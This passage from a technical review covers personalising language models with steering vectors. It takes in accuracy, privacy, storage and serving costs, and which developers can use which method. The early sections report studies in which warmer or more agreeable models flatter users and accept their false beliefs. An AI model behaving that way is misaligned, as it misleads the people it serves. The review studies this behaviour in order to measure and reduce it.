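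The moral questions also show why personalising values is difficult to evaluate. The "correct" answer was the one with broad support among crowdworkers, but a developer who wanted the model to adopt each user's values would count some of the switches as successes. Developers therefore have to decide which moral views a model may adopt before they can test whether it is personalising or flattering.

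### Can a warmer tone reduce accuracy?

Changing only a model's tone can affect the accuracy of its answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 1,617 conversations in a warmer style, kept the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the result. They then tested the models on factual knowledge, medical reasoning, and resistance to common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

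The warm models made 7.4 percentage points more errors on average than the originals, whose error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Training two of the models on colder replies did not have this effect, so the warmth itself seems responsible. When Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to ask two models to be warm, accuracy fell less, and less consistently.

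None of these three studies personalised a model with a steering vector. Their results apply most directly to methods that also put the user's text in the prompt, such as *FleetPilot*. A model steered by a vector without that text might repeat fewer of the user's specific mistakes, since Jumle found that vectors store facts poorly, but it could still have a general tendency to agree with the user.

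Some direct evidence for this comes from Sofroniew and colleagues' steering experiments, in which vectors for positive emotions made Claude more sycophantic. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites work by Shah and colleagues in which a persona's agreeableness correlated with sycophancy at up to 0.87. A slider that makes an assistant more agreeable could therefore also increase flattery. The paper also points to a possible remedy, because vectors for ready-made personas rivalled vectors designed specifically to steer sycophancy.

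A developer should check accuracy at every tone setting that users can choose, including on messages that express sadness or false beliefs. Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal a drop in accuracy. In four of Ibrahim and colleagues' five models, warmth training barely changed scores on general knowledge and mathematics.

### When the user's history replaces the facts

Steering can also correct a personalised model. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied how models with a user's history in the prompt answer questions that have one correct answer for everyone. They built a benchmark of 500 factual questions and 500 questions that required the history, and tested three Llama and Qwen models on half of each set.

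Their method first trains a linear classifier on the activations to estimate the probability $\hat{p}$ that the history is distorting a factual answer. If $h$ is the activation with the history and $v_u$ is the change that the history caused, the correction is

$$\tilde{h} = \begin{cases} h - v_u & \text{if } \hat{p} \ge \tau \\ h + \gamma(\hat{p} - 0.5)\,s & \text{if } \hat{p} < \tau \end{cases}$$

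Here $\tau$ is a threshold, $\gamma$ sets the steering strength, and $s$ points from activations on personal questions towards activations on factual ones. The program removes the history's effect at the chosen layer when the estimate is above the threshold, and makes a smaller adjustment when it is below. With $\gamma = 1$, an estimate of 0.2 gives a coefficient of −0.3, which makes the model rely more on the history.

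On this benchmark, the remedy raised accuracy on factual questions from 9–40%, depending on the model and the type of personalisation, to 58–85%. Accuracy on personal questions fell by at most 3.6 points.

However, the low starting scores are not typical error rates, because Sun and colleagues chose factual questions that resembled the user's past conversations and told the model to answer from the history. A model that follows this instruction will do badly on a question that the history can't answer. Sun and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, which is to tell the model to use the history only for questions about the user. Leaving the history out whenever the classifier detects a factual question might also achieve much of the gain.

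They also simulated teaching, with small models as students. Students with a personalised teacher ended up about 10 points less accurate than those with an ordinary one. But the ordinary teacher had instructions to give detailed, step-by-step explanations, while the personalised one had to be concise, so personalisation may not be the only cause.

### What does a stored profile reveal?

A steering vector may reveal private information about a user, even though it looks like a meaningless list of numbers. Anyone who has the vector and the same model can add it and read the result. At high strength, one of Jumle's memory vectors made the model repeat the name of the user's dog. A thief could also compare a stolen vector with vectors computed from public posts to look for the same author. Nobody seems to have measured how often either attack would work on a personal style vector, so it is safer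 to treat such vectors as personal data.

A reward profile can be easier to interpret, and one with weights for "cheap" or "religious" directly reveals something about the user. It can also contain things the user never stated. When Jain and colleagues asked GPT 4.1 Mini to infer the students' political views from two weeks of ordinary conversations, 71% of the students rated its description as at least somewhat accurate, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.

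Keeping the profile on the user's device, as CoSteer does with private context, reduces the number of people who can read it. Users also can't correct a profile they don't understand, and visible controls such as a list of attributes or a labelled slider are much easier to check than a vector with thousands of coordinates. Bo and colleagues' small study suggests that some people value this control, but it did not test whether users notice and correct a wrong profile. People may also rarely use such controls. Jain and colleagues let participants delete any query they wanted to keep out of the study, and only six of the 38 did so, deleting 14 queries between them.

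Deleting a whole vector is simple, because it is separate from the model's weights. Deleting the influence of one text takes more care. If a vector $s$ is the average of $n$ differences and $d$ is the contribution of one email, the vector without that email is

$$s' = \frac{n s - d}{n - 1}$$

The program has to update the vector before it erases $d$ and the email, because the update requires $d$ or the email from which to compute it. Some methods also train a shared network on many users' histories, as Ma and colleagues do to choose among candidate answers. Deleting one person's profile does not remove anything that network learned from their texts.

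## What does steering cost to run, and who can use it?

To personalise replies by steering, someone has to compute a profile for each user, store it and apply it to every reply. This uses far fewer computing resources than fine-tuning a model for each user, but the saving over a prompt is smaller and depends on the prompt's length.

| Method | Set-up for a new user | Stored per user | Extra work for each reply |
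|---|---|---|---|
| User's texts in the prompt | None | The texts | The model reads a longer prompt |
| Steering vector | The model runs over past texts | One or more vectors | An addition at each steered layer for every token |
| LoRA adapter | A training run | The small added matrices | The server loads the adapter and does some extra multiplication |
| Second model that reads the user's texts | None | The texts | The second model runs for every token |
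| Best-of-N with a shared scorer | None | The texts | The model writes N replies and the scorer rates them |

### Set-up and storage

Chen and colleagues needed about 30 seconds to compute one user's GLASS vectors and 140 seconds to train a personal LoRA adapter. For a million users, that comes to about 350 days of machine time for the vectors and 1,600 days for the adapters. The vectors seem to go out of date slowly, since in one test performance fell by only 1.7% for every 100 new texts not used to compute them.

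Switching models takes more work, because a steering vector describes a direction in one particular model. Vectors from the Llama 2 base model worked in its chat version, but a provider that moves to an unrelated model has to recompute every user's profile. If the provider stores users' histories as text, it can use them with any model.

The storage advantage over LoRA is easy to calculate. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each takes 8,192 bytes, or about 8 KB. A rank-8 LoRA represents the change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix as the product of two thin matrices, with 4,096 × 8 numbers each, or 65,536 in total. If it adapts two square matrices in each of 32 layers, it needs

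$$2 \times 32 \times 65{,}536 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 8.4 \text{ MB}$$

An adapter takes about a thousand times as much storage as a vector. For a million users, the vectors take about 8 GB, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory, and the adapters take about 8.4 TB. Adapters can be larger in practice. Du et al. and Chen et al. both report about 18 MB per user, possibly because their adapters use 4-byte numbers or change more matrices.

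Methods that store vectors for every past interaction lose much of this advantage. FleetPilot keeps two vectors per interaction, or about 16 KB. Du and colleagues limit each user to fewer than 100 vectors, or less than 1 MB. A million users would then need up to 0.8 TB, about a tenth of what the adapters in the example need. Without a limit, a user with 512 past interactions would need as much storage as the adapter.

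GLASS stores one global vector and one for each group of similar requests, so a user with three groups needs four vectors, or about 33 KB. Chen and colleagues report less than 0.01 MB (10 KB) per user, which is only enough for one vector of this size.

Plain text takes even less space than a vector. A 150-word text is about 1 KB, so FleetPilot's two vectors take up roughly 16 times the space of the text they come from. FleetPilot also puts retrieved texts in the prompt, so the server has to store the texts as well as the vectors. Saving storage is therefore a reason to choose a vector over an adapter, but not over a prompt.

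### What does a long prompt cost?

A model reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which is much faster than writing the same number one by one. As it reads, the attention part of each layer saves two vectors for every token, the key and the value. The model reuses these vectors while it writes, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every new token.

With prompt caching, a server also reuses the saved keys and values when a later request begins with the same text. An instruction that all users share therefore takes little computation after the first request. A personal history is useful only for one user's requests, and its cache is large. If a 32-layer model saves a key and a value in each layer for every token, and each contains 1,024 numbers of 2 bytes, a token takes 131 KB. A history of 1,000 tokens then takes 131 MB, or 16,000 times as much as one steering vector.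 A server with many users can't keep all these caches in fast memory, so it will often have to process a user's history again.

Ostermann and colleagues describe prompting as highly compute-efficient. That is true of a short instruction, but less so of a long personal history that the model has to read before every two-line reply. Replacing the history with a single vector would save that compute, but FleetPilot uses both the history and a vector.

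Steering can also make caching less effective. Contrastive Activation Addition steers only the tokens after the prompt, so users with different vectors can share a cached system prompt. FleetPilot also steers while the model reads the prompt, which changes the keys and values in all later layers. Users with different vectors can then share only the part of the cache from before the intervention. Personal LoRA adapters cause the same problem.

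### How much does steering slow the model down?

Adding a vector to one token's activation takes 4,096 additions, while multiplying that activation by a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 17 million multiplications. Steering therefore adds negligible arithmetic. The measured delays probably come mostly from software interrupting an optimised computation to add the vector.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) timed several methods on the aligned Gemma-2-9B, processing one request at a time on an A100 GPU. It also introduces FLAS, in which a small network takes a description of the desired concept and, for every token, recalculates the change to the activation in three steps. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

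| Method | Reading the prompt | Writing each token | Total for a 128-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57 ms | 57 ms | 7.4 s |
| Difference in means | 60 ms | 57 ms | 7.4 s |
| HyperSteer | 182 ms | 58 ms | 7.6 s |
| FLAS | 94 ms | 80 ms | 10.3 s |

HyperSteer more than triples the time before the first token but hardly affects the total response time. Memory is the bigger drawback, because its hypernetwork has 9.2 billion parameters, about as many as the model it steers. FLAS needs only 255 million trained parameters, but replies take about 40% longer. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, it scored higher than the prompt on AxBench's combined measure for concepts outside its training set (1.015 compared with 0.762). These scores don't include most of the side effects that SteerScope measures.

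In other tests, even ordinary vectors caused a delay. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), activation steering raised the time per token on an H100 GPU from about 10 milliseconds to about 15, and the gap grew when the GPU processed several requests at once. The paper's own method changes the saved keys and values instead of intervening at every token, and added almost no delay.

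Providers keep costs down by batching, which means handling requests together so that the GPU can load the weights once and use them for many users. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much steering reduces tokens per second, with and without batching. The test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and vectors filled with zeros, so that steering could not change the length of the replies.

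| What the program steers | One request, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 11% | 10% | 14% | 4% |
| All layers | 21% | 12% | 16% | 6% |
| All layers, three vectors | 34% | 19% | 23% | 9% |

Here batching reduced the relative overhead of steering, the opposite of the earlier result, so the overhead depends heavily on the implementation. The percentages would probably be lower for a larger model, because its own computation takes longer.

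Choosing a steering vector can take longer than adding it. FleetPilot increased total generation time by 6% for abstracts, 15% for headlines and 16% for web functions. Du and colleagues attribute most of the increase to retrieving the right vectors from the user's history.

Steering with a second model usually takes more computing resources. Proxy-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model with two 7-billion-parameter models adds about 20% to the computation for each token, while Alignment-Aware Decoding runs two models of the same size, which doubles it. CoSteer also needs an exchange between the cloud and the user's device for every token. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, communication alone adds 25 seconds to a 500-token reply. Sending logits for a 100,000-token vocabulary at 2 bytes each would transfer 100 MB over the same reply.

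Best-of-16 generates 4,800 tokens to return a 300-token reply. The server can process the prompt once and generate all the candidates in one batch, so the user may not wait much longer if the GPU has spare capacity. The provider still pays to generate the extra tokens and score the candidates.

### Does serving software support steering?

Many research libraries for steering are too slow for a public service. With every layer steered, Xu and colleagues' EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens per second on long replies, compared with 653 for one research library and 317 for another. EasySteer gets most of its speed from vLLM, a widely used open-source program that serves language models to many users.

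vLLM itself does not let developers read or change a model's activations, according to Ko, Fang and Chen (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*. They explain that leaving out features of this kind can make a model considerably cheaper to run. Their plug-in adds activation steering to vLLM. A configuration file specifies the vector, the layers and the strength, and individual requests can override these settings. The plug-in includes the steering step in the fixed sequences of GPU operations that vLLM records in advance, which keeps the delay small. In a demonstration at ICML, a machine-learning conference, a small Phi-3 model took about 2.7 seconds in vLLM with or without steering. Steering the same model in a standard research library took about 25 seconds.

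A personalised service also has to apply different vectors to different users in the same batch. *vLLM-Lens*, another plug-in, tracks which tokens belong to which request and applies each request's vector only to its own tokens. Its developers have used it to read activations in open models with up to a trillion parameters. Models that large are split across many GPUs, and *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to steer a model split this way without running it a second time or losing the saved keys and values.

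Steering an open model is therefore technically practical, but someone still has to find a vector that works. Feng and colleagues prepared theirs for one task in about 15 minutes of computation. Finding a suitable layer and strength can take longer. When Ramp Labs steered a Qwen model, only a few middle layers and a narrow range of strengths gave useful results. Beyond that range, the model switched to Mandarin, and the team moved to Google's Gemma 3 27B.

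### Who can use which method?

Activation steering requires control over the program that runs the model. The developer of a closed model has this control, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. A company that rents an open-weight model from a hosting service may not have it, because the service may accept only text input.

A company that builds on a closed model can always change the prompt. It can also use best-of-N, which needs only finished replies, although the company pays for every candidate. Some closed services have also returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens or accepted a logit bias, a fixed number that the service adds to the logits of chosen tokens. Support varies between providers and models, so the company should check the current documentation before relying on either.

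A logit bias is a crude form of steering because it stays the same at every step. SWAI's bonus depends on which tokens are likely, so it needs the probabilities at each step. Combining two models usually requires more access, because the program needs both models' logits for the same candidates before it can choose the next token.

Ordinary users of a chat service depend on the settings it provides, such as custom instructions, a choice of personality, or memory. Custom instructions are a form of prompting, because the model receives them as text with each request. A personality setting could work through a system prompt, a fine-tuned model or a steering vector, and users can't tell which from the replies alone.

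Developers of closed models have steered them. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had strengthened an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in research experiments. Neither case is evidence that Anthropic steers the models it normally offers to customers.

The developer of a closed model can use training for behaviour that every user should get, since this adds nothing to the cost of a reply, and keep steering vectors for settings that differ between users. A company that runs an open model can test a vector in a day or two with one of the vLLM plug-ins. It should first measure the cost of using a short, cached instruction on the same server, which may be cheaper than steering.

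Someone who uses a closed chat service can put a few of their own texts in the prompt, or ask the model to describe their style and save the description as a custom instruction. They could also run a small open model at home and steer it, which would keep their texts private. But the small model may write worse than the closed one, and a personal vector is unlikely to make up the difference.
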